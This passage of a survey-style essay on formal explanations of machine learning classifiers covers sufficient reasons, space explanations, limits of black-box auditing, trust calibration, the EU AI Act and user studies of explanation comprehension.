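| Thyroid | 21 | 2.6% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
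| Banknote | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 18.2% | 21.3% |
| Bupa (liver disorders) | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Car | 6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |
| Wine | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 14.0% |

For forests, the gain ranged from almost nothing to a factor of more than ten. The best explanation took 33 seconds to compute on average, and more than three minutes for the wine data. Even so, a single explanation seldom covered more than a quarter of the feature space. The coverage measure also treats all combinations of values as equally likely, so some of the covered inputs may never occur. Izza and colleagues offer a version that weights each range by its share of the training data. They argue that the broadest explanation is the most likely to seem sensible to a person, which is plausible but untested.

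### Explanations that relate features to each other

Ranges can cover at most half of the approved applicants in the debt example, because the bank's rule concerns the sum of two features. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, remove this restriction. Their space explanation is any logical formula φ about the features such that

∀x ∈ F: φ(x) → κ(x) = c,

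where *c* is the predicted class. In the running example, "x₄ = 1, and x₁ = 0 or x₃ = 1" is a space explanation that combines both sufficient reasons and covers all six of their inputs.

The method starts from two contradictory statements, one that the features have the instance's values and the other that the network assigns a different class. A solver proves the contradiction. From this proof, the program extracts a third statement, called a Craig interpolant, which follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and refers only to the features. The interpolant is therefore true of the instance, and every input that satisfies it receives the same class as the instance. A contradiction can have many interpolants. In the debt example, "the total is at most $10,000" and "both debts are exactly $1,000" are both interpolants. One of the five extraction algorithms that Labbaf and colleagues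 tried did little more than return the original instance.

They compared the methods on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. The figures are averages per patient:

| Explanation | Features not tied to a single value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Inflated | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
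| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The first column of figures counts a feature even if it can vary only slightly, so it does not measure coverage. Labbaf and colleagues also checked whether either kind of explanation contained the other. Usually neither did, because each covered some patients that the other missed. When they applied their method to an inflated explanation instead of the original instance, the result was always larger than that explanation.

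The gain comes with explanations that are harder to read. A doctor can read nine conditions on single features, but probably not 51 inequalities that each combine several features. Removing superfluous conditions cut the number to about six, but took eight seconds per patient and ran out of time on the two larger networks. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the formulas had at least 209 conditions whenever the method freed any feature. Labbaf and colleagues call their explanations more meaningful to users, but did not test this with users.

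### An auditor who sees only decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many cases an outside auditor would need to check whether a company's explanations are true when the company keeps its model secret. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the company's decision and explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region R*ₓ* around the case x and a simple classifier g*ₓ* that is supposed to match the company's classifier *f* in that region. An inflated explanation has this form, with a set of ranges as the region and a simple classifier that assigns one class throughout it. Anchors and LIME also have this form, but SHAP does not, because its scores do not come with a region.

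The local loss of an explanation is the probability that it is wrong about a random case in its region:

L(x) = Pr( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ ).

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ. The explainability loss is the share of cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ:

L_γ = Pr( L(x) ≥ γ ).

If γ is 0.1 and the explainability loss is 0.2, a fifth of the explanations are wrong for at least a tenth of the people they cover.

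The difficulty of the audit depends on the locality λ, which is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any auditing method, some classifier and explanations with locality λ will defeat it. The auditor's estimate of the explainability loss will be wrong with a probability of at least one third if the number of cases is at most

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

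Here, ε is the larger of the two errors the auditor will accept, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required number of cases is almost proportional to 1/λ. The paper also gives a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the region size is the main obstacle. The explanations in the impossibility proof are sets of ranges with a single class, the same form as an inflated explanation.

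Pooling weak evidence from many regions can fail to reveal the explainability loss. For example, every explanation at one company might be wrong for 10 percent of the people it covers, while at a second company half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20 percent. With a tolerance of 15 percent, the explainability loss is 0 at the first company and 50 percent at the second. But if the auditor can check each explanation against only one other person, they will find an error rate of about 10 percent at both. Checking against two people would help, because both checks would fail for 1 percent of the explanations at the first company and 2 percent at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder pairs, for which even several checks per region give the auditor no information.

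Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose that an explanation gives a range for each feature, that half the population falls within each range, and that the features are independent:

| Features in the explanation | Share of the population in the region | Cases needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 102,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | about 105 million |
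| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 107 billion |

A company cannot always avoid this by offering broader explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a population spread evenly over three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. Any explanation of a point on the outer sphere that consists of a ball and a linear classifier is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 dimensions and one in 69 trillion with 30.

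Experiments by Rocha Filho and colleagues show the same problem in ordinary data. For the larger datasets, their explanations were provably correct, but each covered almost no cases other than the one it explained, so even an auditor with the entire dataset could have tested hardly any of them. Distance-restricted explanations apply to even smaller regions.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations can never audit a company. This conclusion is too strong when the data has few features and the explanations are broad, and they accept that anchors can be auditable in that case. For high-dimensional data, they see no alternative to an auditor with more access to the model.

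### What publishing the model changes

If the company publishes its model, an auditor can check a formal explanation by running the solver again. The size of the region no longer matters, because the solver covers every input in it, including those that no sample would contain. The auditor also doesn't need to assume anything about the population, because a valid explanation has zero local loss under any distribution.

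If the model stays secret, the auditor cannot check the proof, and the theorem applies to formal explanations as much as to any others. The auditor's only advantage is that a single counterexample refutes a formal explanation, but the auditor must first come across a person whom the explanation covers and who received a different decision.

Publishing the model leaves some problems unsolved. The company may use a different model from the one it publishes. An auditor can compare the published model's output with real decisions, but might miss a difference that affects few people. The company can still choose which of many sufficient reasons to show. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a low explainability loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the classifier and still mislead in other ways.

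An auditor who has the model can ask about all of it at once, without having to piece it together from explanations of single decisions.

### Questions about the whole classifier

A set S of features is globally sufficient when any two inputs that agree on it receive the same class:

∀x, y ∈ F: (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(y).

This definition does not refer to any instance. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that every classifier has exactly one such set without superfluous features. It consists of the features that Capdevielle and Cifuentes call useful. A feature is useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. A globally sufficient set must include every useful feature, because otherwise two inputs could agree on the set and still belong to different classes. It needs no others, because the remaining features can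 change one after another without affecting the class. In the running example, all four features are useful, so the global explanation is {1, 2, 3, 4}, although two features are enough to explain the instance.

Because there is only one such set, some global questions are easier than their local counterparts. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The smallest globally sufficient set, however, is the only irredundant one, so a program can find it by testing each feature once. For a decision tree, the program quickly tests a feature by comparing pairs of paths to find two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different classes. For a neural network, each test is hard, but one test per feature is still enough.

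For linear models, by contrast, the global question is harder than the local one. Suppose a bank awards points for each feature and approves anyone with at least 100. To find a smallest sufficient reason for an approval, a program calculates how many points the applicant could lose on each feature. It then fixes the features with the largest possible losses until the rest can no longer bring the total below 100. For the global question, a feature worth a single point is useful only if the other features can add up to exactly 99, and deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is NP-hard.

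If a protected characteristic is not on the list of useful features, an auditor can conclude that the classifier never uses it directly. The list does not show how the classifier combines the features.

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use "global" in a weaker sense. They explain a prediction with a rule, and every case in the dataset that meets the rule's conditions has the same prediction. Each condition excludes some of the cases with a different prediction, and the method searches for a small set of conditions that together exclude them all. It can instead search for the rule with the greatest support, which is the number of cases that meet the conditions. The method needs only the model's outputs, and it took seconds to explain models trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO.

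Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) quote one of these rules in *Explaining with Greater Support*. The model predicted default for all 594 people in the data with an external risk score of at most 63 and an average time on file of at most 48 months. Anyone with the data and the predictions can check this by counting. As with a reason that is sufficient over a sample, the next person who meets these conditions may still be an exception, but the support shows the operator how many cases the rule is based on. Peng and colleagues extend the method to rules that allow a limited share of exceptions to gain greater support.

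### Harmless explanations of an unfair model

Explanations can cover the whole feature space and still fail to show that a model is unfair. Suppose a bank's classifier uses only the applicant's credit band and working hours. It approves everyone in the high band and refuses everyone in the low band. In the middle band, it approves people who work full-time and refuses those who work part-time. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. The credit bands are distributed identically in both groups, but half of the women in the middle band work part-time, compared with a tenth of the men:

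| Credit band | Hours | Decision | Sufficient reason | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Any | Approve | {credit band} | 200 | 200 |
| Middle | Full-time | Approve | {credit band, hours} | 300 | 540 |
| Middle | Part-time | Refuse | {credit band, hours} | 300 | 60 |
| Low | Any | Refuse | {credit band} | 200 | 200 |

Every explanation here is provably sufficient and contains nothing superfluous. None mentions sex, and each looks like ordinary banking practice. Yet the bank refuses 50 percent of the women and 26 percent of the men. If people in the middle band repay equally often whether they work full-time or part-time, the bank refuses 300 women and 60 men for a reason unrelated to whether they would repay.

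The four explanations cover every possible applicant, so an auditor who collects them knows the entire classifier and can prove that it ignores sex. The explanations do not reveal the unfairness, because it depends on facts outside the classifier, namely who works part-time and who repays.

Direct discrimination would be harder to hide. If the bank refused part-time workers in the middle band only when they were women, sex would be a necessary feature of those refusals, so every sufficient reason for them would include it.

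To detect indirect discrimination, the auditor needs each applicant's sex and the decision they received, as well as repayment records to judge whether the difference is justified. A few hundred decisions would be enough to reveal a gap between 50 and 26 percent, because each group contains half of the applicants. But the same sample might contain no one on whom to test an explanation based on 20 features.

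## The argument from proved explanations to appropriate trust

An operator usually has to act on a single case before anyone knows the outcome, whereas an auditor can compare thousands of decisions with what later happened to the people concerned. Supporters of formal explanations hope that a proof about the classifier will help the operator decide when to follow it. Whether a proof can help depends on what kind of trust the operator needs.

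### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. A person trusts a system when they expect it to help them achieve their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they would suffer if it failed. People tend to rely on systems they trust, but an operator may trust an automated control and still leave it off because starting it takes too long.

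Trust in a system is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Too much or too little trust can do harm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution. Trust is well calibrated if its level matches the system's capability, and it has high resolution if it rises and falls with that capability. Suppose the bank's classifier is right about 90 of 100 applications. A loan officer who expects that accuracy has well-calibrated trust. But an officer who trusts every prediction equally will follow all of them, including the ten mistakes. To do better, the officer has to trust the right predictions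 more than the wrong ones. An accuracy test can provide calibration, while explanations are supposed to provide resolution.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds that people trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A sufficient reason can warrant trust that every applicant who matches it will get the same answer. The loan officer also needs to know whether approved applicants will repay, which is a different contract.

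According to *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020), early researchers mostly wanted explanations to increase acceptance of their systems rather than appropriate trust. Later, one group still wanted explanations that would create enough trust to stop people from interfering with their home heating. The phrase "appropriate trust" came into common use after DARPA, the US defense research agency, announced a program on explainable AI in August 2016.

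An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing will stop operators from overriding wrong predictions as well as right ones. Davis and colleagues therefore warn against designing explanations to increase trust. They recommend measuring how well people perform a task with and without the explanation, and letting trust grow from experience with a useful system.

### From proof to reliance

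In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) argue for formal explanations with a story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank refuses Clive, citing his age (between 30 and 45) and his income (between 50,000 and 70,000). Bessie is baffled, because the bank approved her application for exactly the same reasons.

A heuristic method can produce such a pair of explanations. Two sufficient reasons cannot conflict in this way, because everyone who matches a sufficient reason gets the same decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that similar situations occurred up to 99.7 percent of the time in earlier experiments on some datasets and models. They argue that trustworthy AI needs explanations with "reliable guarantees of soundness" and conclude that formal methods are "the only viable alternative" in high-risk settings. *Disproving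 XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) also rejects the main heuristic methods "in domains where trust matters".

To get from a sound explanation to appropriate trust, the argument needs several further steps that concern the operator:

1. The explanation is true of the classifier.
2. The operator understands what the explanation establishes and what it leaves open.
3. The operator can compare the stated reason with what they know about the case.
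4. A good match is a sign that the prediction is correct, and a bad match is a sign of an error.
5. The operator's reliance will therefore follow the classifier's reliability.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev state and defend only the first premise in detail. They touch on understanding when they suggest that listing several reasons would help a decision maker, and when they concede that some explanations may be too long for people to process. The comparison with the case and its value as a sign of error remain implicit. In both papers they also write about building trust, but they don't say that an explanation should lower trust when the classifier is wrong. So the conclusion about appropriate trust is a charitable reading of their argument.

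Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021) come closer to stating the comparison in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*. They describe a clinician who confirms that a model uses the same features she would consider. But this description concerns LIME and SHAP, and they consider such confirmation less useful than knowing when the model is unsafe.

### What a true explanation adds

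A correct proof establishes the first premise, provided that the formula matches the deployed classifier and the software has no bugs of the kind that affected PyXAI. Heuristic explanations often fail the same test. Marques-Silva summarizes earlier experiments in which a solver checked rules from Anchors against boosted trees:

| Dataset | Not sufficient | Sufficient but redundant | Sufficient and irredundant |
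|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Adult | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| German | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

He acknowledges that some of the counterexamples may be impossible inputs, and later work that accounted for known links between features found fewer failures on average. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the rules fail on real cases.

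For an operator, the proof is most useful when an explanation looks wrong. If LIME gives a high weight to an absurd feature, the fault may lie with the classifier or with LIME. If an absurd feature appears in a proved sufficient reason, the operator knows that the classifier's answer depends on it for at least some inputs. (Those inputs may be impossible, like the pregnant man in the earlier example, unless the proof excluded them.)

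The proof also guarantees a kind of consistency, since the bank could no longer give Clive and Bessie the same reason for opposite decisions. But a bank can consistently refuse reliable borrowers, and Clive would still not know whether he was one of them.

### Understanding and comparing

A reader can easily read too much into a sufficient reason. "Age and income guarantee refusal" does not mean that no other feature matters, since the same refusal may have many other sufficient reasons, or that people of that age and income fail to repay. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, warn that explanations create unjustified trust when people present them as more rigorous and complete than they are. A formal explanation is rigorous about the classifier, but that rigour may make its incompleteness easier to overlook.

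The length of explanations is another obstacle. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite George Miller's 1956 work on the limits of human information processing, known for its estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. Sufficient reasons for random forests can contain several times that many items.

To compare a reason with the case, the operator also needs to understand the features it uses. A doctor can judge whether a lump has an irregular edge, but not whether pixel 412 should matter. The comparison is most likely to help when the doctor knows something that isn't in the classifier's inputs, such as that the patient has had a previous operation. An operator who sees only those inputs can still disagree with how the classifier used them, but has no new facts to add.

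### The same proof for right and wrong predictions

The main objection is to the claim that a good match is a sign of a correct prediction. A sufficient set is defined in terms of the classifier, the instance and the feature space, but not the true answer. A wrong prediction therefore has sufficient reasons just as rigorous as those of a right one.

Suppose the decision tree in the running example predicts whether a lump is cancer (class 1) or harmless (class 0). Its features are whether the patient is under 40 (x₁), has a family history of cancer (x₂), has a lump that has grown (x₃), and has a lump with an irregular edge (x₄). Two patients have the values (0, 0, 1, 1). Both are at least 40 and have no family history, and both have a growing lump with an irregular edge. The tree predicts cancer for both, with the same sufficient reasons:

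- The patient is at least 40 and the lump has an irregular edge.
- The lump has grown and has an irregular edge.

One patient has cancer, and the other has harmless scar tissue from an earlier operation. Any explanation computed from only the tree and these four values will be the same for both patients, so it cannot show which prediction is wrong. If every true diagnosis were reversed, the tree's correct predictions would become wrong and vice versa, but all its formal explanations would stay the same.

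A doctor who knows about the operation may realize that the scar accounts for the irregular edge. The edge is a necessary feature, so it appears in whichever reason the doctor sees. The explanation helps here because the doctor supplies a fact that the tree lacks. A doctor who does not know about the operation sees a medically sensible reason and may become more confident in a wrong prediction. A doctor may also distrust a correct prediction when the classifier uses a pattern that doctors have not yet learned to recognize.

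McDermid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. Methods for explaining AI describe how a model produces its output, but they do not supply a normative explanation, which gives good reasons for holding a belief or taking an action. Only the people who chose the data and trained the model can explain why a feature should carry so much weight.

### How strong the sign has to be

Even a sign that does distinguish right from wrong predictions may be too weak to justify overriding the classifier. Suppose it is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. The explanation conflicts with the doctor's knowledge in 70 percent of the wrong predictions but only 10 percent of the right ones:

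| Comparison | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 810 | 30 | 96% |
| Bad match | 90 | 70 | 56% |

The comparison is informative, because a good match raises the chance that the prediction is right from 90 to 96 percent. But a doctor who reverses every prediction with a bad match corrects 70 errors and introduces 90 new ones, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 900 to 880.

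With two classes and equally costly errors, reversing these predictions helps only if most of them are wrong. For a classifier with 90 percent accuracy, a bad match must be more than nine times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. In the example it is only seven times as common. A more accurate classifier requires a better comparison by the operator. At 99 percent accuracy, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

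The doctor could instead order a further test for the 160 patients with a bad match. This could reveal 70 of the 100 errors without reversing any correct prediction because of the explanation alone. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on its cost and accuracy. Experiments with people are needed to find out how informative such comparisons are in practice.

### Finding bad reasons in a model

Defenders of formal explanations can reply that it is useful to expose a classifier's bad reasons, even if finding good ones proves little. If a hospital's classifier predicts cancer because of which scanner took the image, the doctor has grounds to doubt the classifier whether or not it is right about this patient, since it could fail when the hospital replaces the scanner.

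This reply is sound, but the operator may see a sensible explanation while another explanation contains the absurd feature. Someone investigating the model should therefore ask for all the relevant features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a refused loan, where it would be crucial to know whether any explanation contains the applicant's gender.

Such questions often suit developers and auditors better than operators, because developers and auditors have more time, can examine many cases, and can compare predictions with known outcomes. Davis and colleagues list separate uses of explanations: debugging and validation, choosing between models, understanding a model, working alongside it, and challenging its decisions. Only some of these require a person to tell from the explanation whether the current prediction is right.

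Morales and colleagues demonstrated one use of this kind on a dataset that describes breast masses by 30 numerical features. They trained a random forest of ten trees, each at most ten tests deep. For each case, a solver searched a small region around the input for a point that the forest classified differently. If it found none, the program enlarged the region by 1 percent and tried again. This procedure identified, with proof, the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction.

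The forest misclassified 17 test cases, and the method explained these as readily as the correct predictions. Together, the explanations of the errors suggested that raising one feature, "worst concavity", by 5 to 10 percent would correct them. This pattern might help a developer find badly placed thresholds in the forest, but Morales and colleagues had to know which predictions were wrong to find it.

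They also suggest that, during diagnosis, a doctor may want to repeat a laboratory test or order a more precise one if a small change in its result would reverse the prediction. The doctor can follow this advice without judging whether the model's reasoning is medically sensible. Morales and colleagues left studies with people to future work.

### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

An ordinary sufficient reason can cover both confident and uncertain predictions. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of two iris flowers that a model classifies as *setosa*, the first with 98 percent confidence and the second with 51 percent. The same petal length and width are sufficient for both predictions, so this explanation doesn't show that the model is almost undecided about the second flower.

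They address this for boosted trees with two classes, whose outputs add up to a score S(x). A positive score means class +1 and a negative one class −1, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−S(x))) converts the score into the model's confidence in class +1. For a prediction of class +1, Chagas and colleagues define the minimum confidence threshold of a set E of features as

MCT(E) = min { S(x) : x*ᵢ* = v*ᵢ* for every *i* in E }.

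The worst score is the lowest score among all inputs that match the explanation. For class −1, it is the highest score instead, because that is the one closest to zero. A confidence-aware explanation must keep the worst score at or beyond a threshold τ that the user chooses, and it must contain no superfluous feature. With τ = 0, the method gives an ordinary sufficient reason.

The deletion algorithm still works, but it now keeps a feature fixed whenever letting it vary would make the worst score miss the threshold. Fixing more features can only remove inputs from consideration, so it never makes the worst score worse. The threshold cannot be stricter than the instance's own score, because the instance always matches its own explanation.

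In one case from the Adult dataset, the model's confidence was 98 percent, but the ordinary explanation with five features guaranteed only 51 percent. An explanation that dropped occupation and age and added three other features, for a total of six, raised the guarantee to 89 percent.

Chagas and colleagues explained 100 randomly chosen cases from each class in four datasets. These are the averages for class +1, with the threshold set at half or three quarters of the instance's score:

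| Dataset | Confidence in the case | Ordinary reason: guarantee, features | Half the score: guarantee, features | Three quarters: guarantee, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 84% | 59%, 3.5 | 77%, 4.4 | 81%, 5.3 |
| Adult | 87% | 58%, 4.9 | 79%, 5.6 | 84%, 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 99% | 62%, 3.3 | 97%, 6.0 | 99%, 8.0 |
| Spambase | 92% | 52%, 13.3 | 83%, 17.5 | 89%, 19.1 |

The guarantee from an ordinary reason was often little better than a coin toss, even when the model was confident about the case. A separate search found an equally long explanation with a better guarantee for 1 to 34 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and class. Chagas and colleagues call the usual increase in length modest, partly because they measure it against the total number of features. It may not seem modest to someone who has to read the explanation. At the strictest threshold, the average length more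 than doubled for Mushroom and grew by 44 percent for Spambase.

The new guarantee also covers only the model's behavior, so it doesn't establish that a prediction is correct. The model computes the confidence itself, and it can be confidently wrong about a patient with scar tissue. The developers first have to check that predictions with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. If they are, the operator can judge how reliable the current prediction is from that prediction's confidence, without an explanation. The minimum confidence mainly adds information about other inputs that match the explanation, or about the same patient if some of the unlisted measurements are wrong.

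### The most an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate how much an explanation could at best contribute to a decision. They imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each possible piece of information goes with each true state of the world and always chooses the best action. If V is the information, *s* the true state, *a* the action and *u*(*a*, *s*) the value of the outcome, the agent's expected performance is

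R(V) = E*ᵥ* [ max*ₐ* E*ₛ* [ *u*(*a*, *s*) | V = *v* ] ].

For each possible piece of information *v*, the agent works out the expected value of every action and picks the highest. R(V) is the average of these highest values. If X contains all the features of a case and ∅ means no information about it, the most that better use of the features can add is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅).

In an example from the paper, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount, here 0.5. Suppose that 40 percent of patients have the disease, and that their features divide them into two equal groups in which 70 and 10 percent have it:

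| Information | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | No biopsies | 0.5 |
| Features | Biopsies in the high-risk group only | 0.6 |
| Features, prediction and explanation | Biopsies in the high-risk group only | 0.6 |

The features are worth 0.1, but the explanation adds nothing to them. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation, even a formal proof, never adds anything for the ideal agent, because a program computes it from the features and the prediction, which the agent already has. By the same reasoning, the prediction is worthless to an ideal agent who has all the features the model uses, so the theorem is not an argument against explanations in particular. It shows that explanations can help only people who do not already make full use of the information they have.

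Real doctors are such people, and an explanation may draw their attention to something they missed. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure how much value a person's unaided decisions leave unused. If the doctor's decisions in the example already carry information worth 0.58, no explanation based on the same features can add more than 0.02 to the best use of that information. A hospital can estimate this figure before buying an explanation tool. For data on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimate the full value of the features at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the agent could achieve without them. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar cases conveyed far less than that on their own. Guo and colleagues did not test formal explanations.

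A sufficient reason might help a busy doctor by shortening the list of features to read, but the features that determine the classifier's answer do not necessarily determine the diagnosis. In the example with the lump, neither sufficient reason includes family history, which may still affect the patient's risk. A doctor who reads only the explanation would overlook it.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that an explanation helps people decide only if they can use it to verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can also be useful if it is correlated with the true state or helps people use what they know. They reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that even randomly highlighted words improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for LIME's highlights, so truth about the model was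 evidently not the only thing that helped. A formal explanation lets an operator or their software verify what the classifier would do, which is different from verifying that its recommendation is right.

### What the AI Act requires

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite the European Union's draft AI Act as evidence that high-risk uses need trustworthy AI. The final Act contains three provisions on the subject:

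- Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as a bank or hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's level of accuracy and known circumstances that could create risks.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Besides understanding the system's limits and staying alert to automation bias, the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it.
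- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a proof or prescribes a method of explanation. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help people understand the output. The accuracy figures in Article 13 help operators judge how much to trust the system, which a sufficient reason cannot do on its own. Article 86 is closest to Clive's case, since it concerns the person who receives the decision. An explanation that misdescribes the classifier would hardly be meaningful to him, but the article sets no standard for proving that an explanation is true.

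The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to a July 2026 report in *The National Law Review*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

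## Experiments with people who read explanations

Even when a proof establishes that an explanation is true of a classifier, people may misunderstand the explanation, apply it beyond its limits, or fail to use it to catch a mistake. Researchers have tested for these problems by giving people heatmaps, feature scores, curves, decision trees and short lists of reasons. None of these experiments used sufficient reasons proved by a solver, so applying their results to formal explanations takes some care.

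### How much correctness matters

The case for proofs rests on the assumption that false explanations do harm. Earlier experiments support this when the explanation is plainly false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of them. In one, people classified birds with help from an AI, and explanations that contradicted the picture made them less accurate, especially the non-experts. In another, people identified architectural styles, and incorrect explanations left them worse at the task even after the AI's help ended. The third used logic puzzles and found a similar pattern. These experiments compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones, but heuristic explanations are often partly correct.

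Baer and colleagues therefore tested explanations with different degrees of correctness. They showed 200 people jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. Each curve contained one added bump, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, spanning 15 percent of its length. The random ups and downs in the rest of the curve were about as large, so the bump was hard to find without help. A heatmap supposedly showed which part of the curve had determined the AI's answer. For one group, it highlighted exactly the bump. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the bump.

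After 20 practice curves with feedback, each participant predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves. Guessing would have given 50 percent. The participants also described the pattern that they thought the AI used:

| Overlap with the bump | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
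| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

A heatmap that was 70 percent correct was almost useless, and making it less correct made little difference. Lowering correctness from 100 to 85 percent reduced the average score by 6.6 points, but this result was inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to avoid badly wrong explanations, but only weak evidence that a perfectly correct explanation is better than a nearly correct one.

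Of the 51 participants who saw a fully correct heatmap, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers correctly, while many of the others scored near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the pattern; nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the highlighting and didn't mention the curve underneath.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, 40 and 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the group with correct heatmaps. This supports the use of proofs, because if readers can't tell from their own sense of understanding that an explanation is wrong, someone else has to check it before they see it.

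Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about formal explanations. First, the heatmaps showed participants where to look but not what to look for, so they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant class A. A sufficient reason gives both the feature values and the class, which leaves less to discover. Second, the simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. A proof guarantees only that an explanation is correct about the AI. Baer and colleagues suggest varying these two kinds of correctness separately in a future study, to find out whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it correctly.

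### Reading too much into a true explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this on 200 people, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. To make sure the explanations were faithful, they used only logistic regression models and decision trees, whose workings are fully visible. The models supposedly diagnosed diseases such as diabetes. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, one on information the explanation contained and one on information it did not.

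A counterfactual explanation described a small change to two features that would alter the prediction. Many readers assumed that those two features were the most important ones, but the explanation did not show whether they were.

Participants judged the first statement correctly 85 percent of the time for a plot of how the prediction varied with two features, 68 percent for a chart of feature importance, 53 percent for counterfactuals, and 50 percent for a description of the model's structure. They did much worse on the second statement, judging it correctly 39 percent of the time for counterfactuals and significantly less often for the other three kinds of explanation. Participants who understood the contents of the explanations well were no better at recognizing what was missing.

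People who were right about information that an explanation contained were more confident than people who were wrong. The pattern reversed for two of the four kinds of missing information, feature importance and model structure, where people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations easiest to understand are also the easiest to misread. Their evidence is mixed. Readers did worse on missing information with the two easiest kinds than with counterfactuals, but not significantly worse than with the description of the model's structure, which was just as hard to understand as the counterfactuals. Only one statement tested this for each kind of explanation, so the wording may also have mattered. The evidence is stronger that most readers missed the limits of all four kinds.

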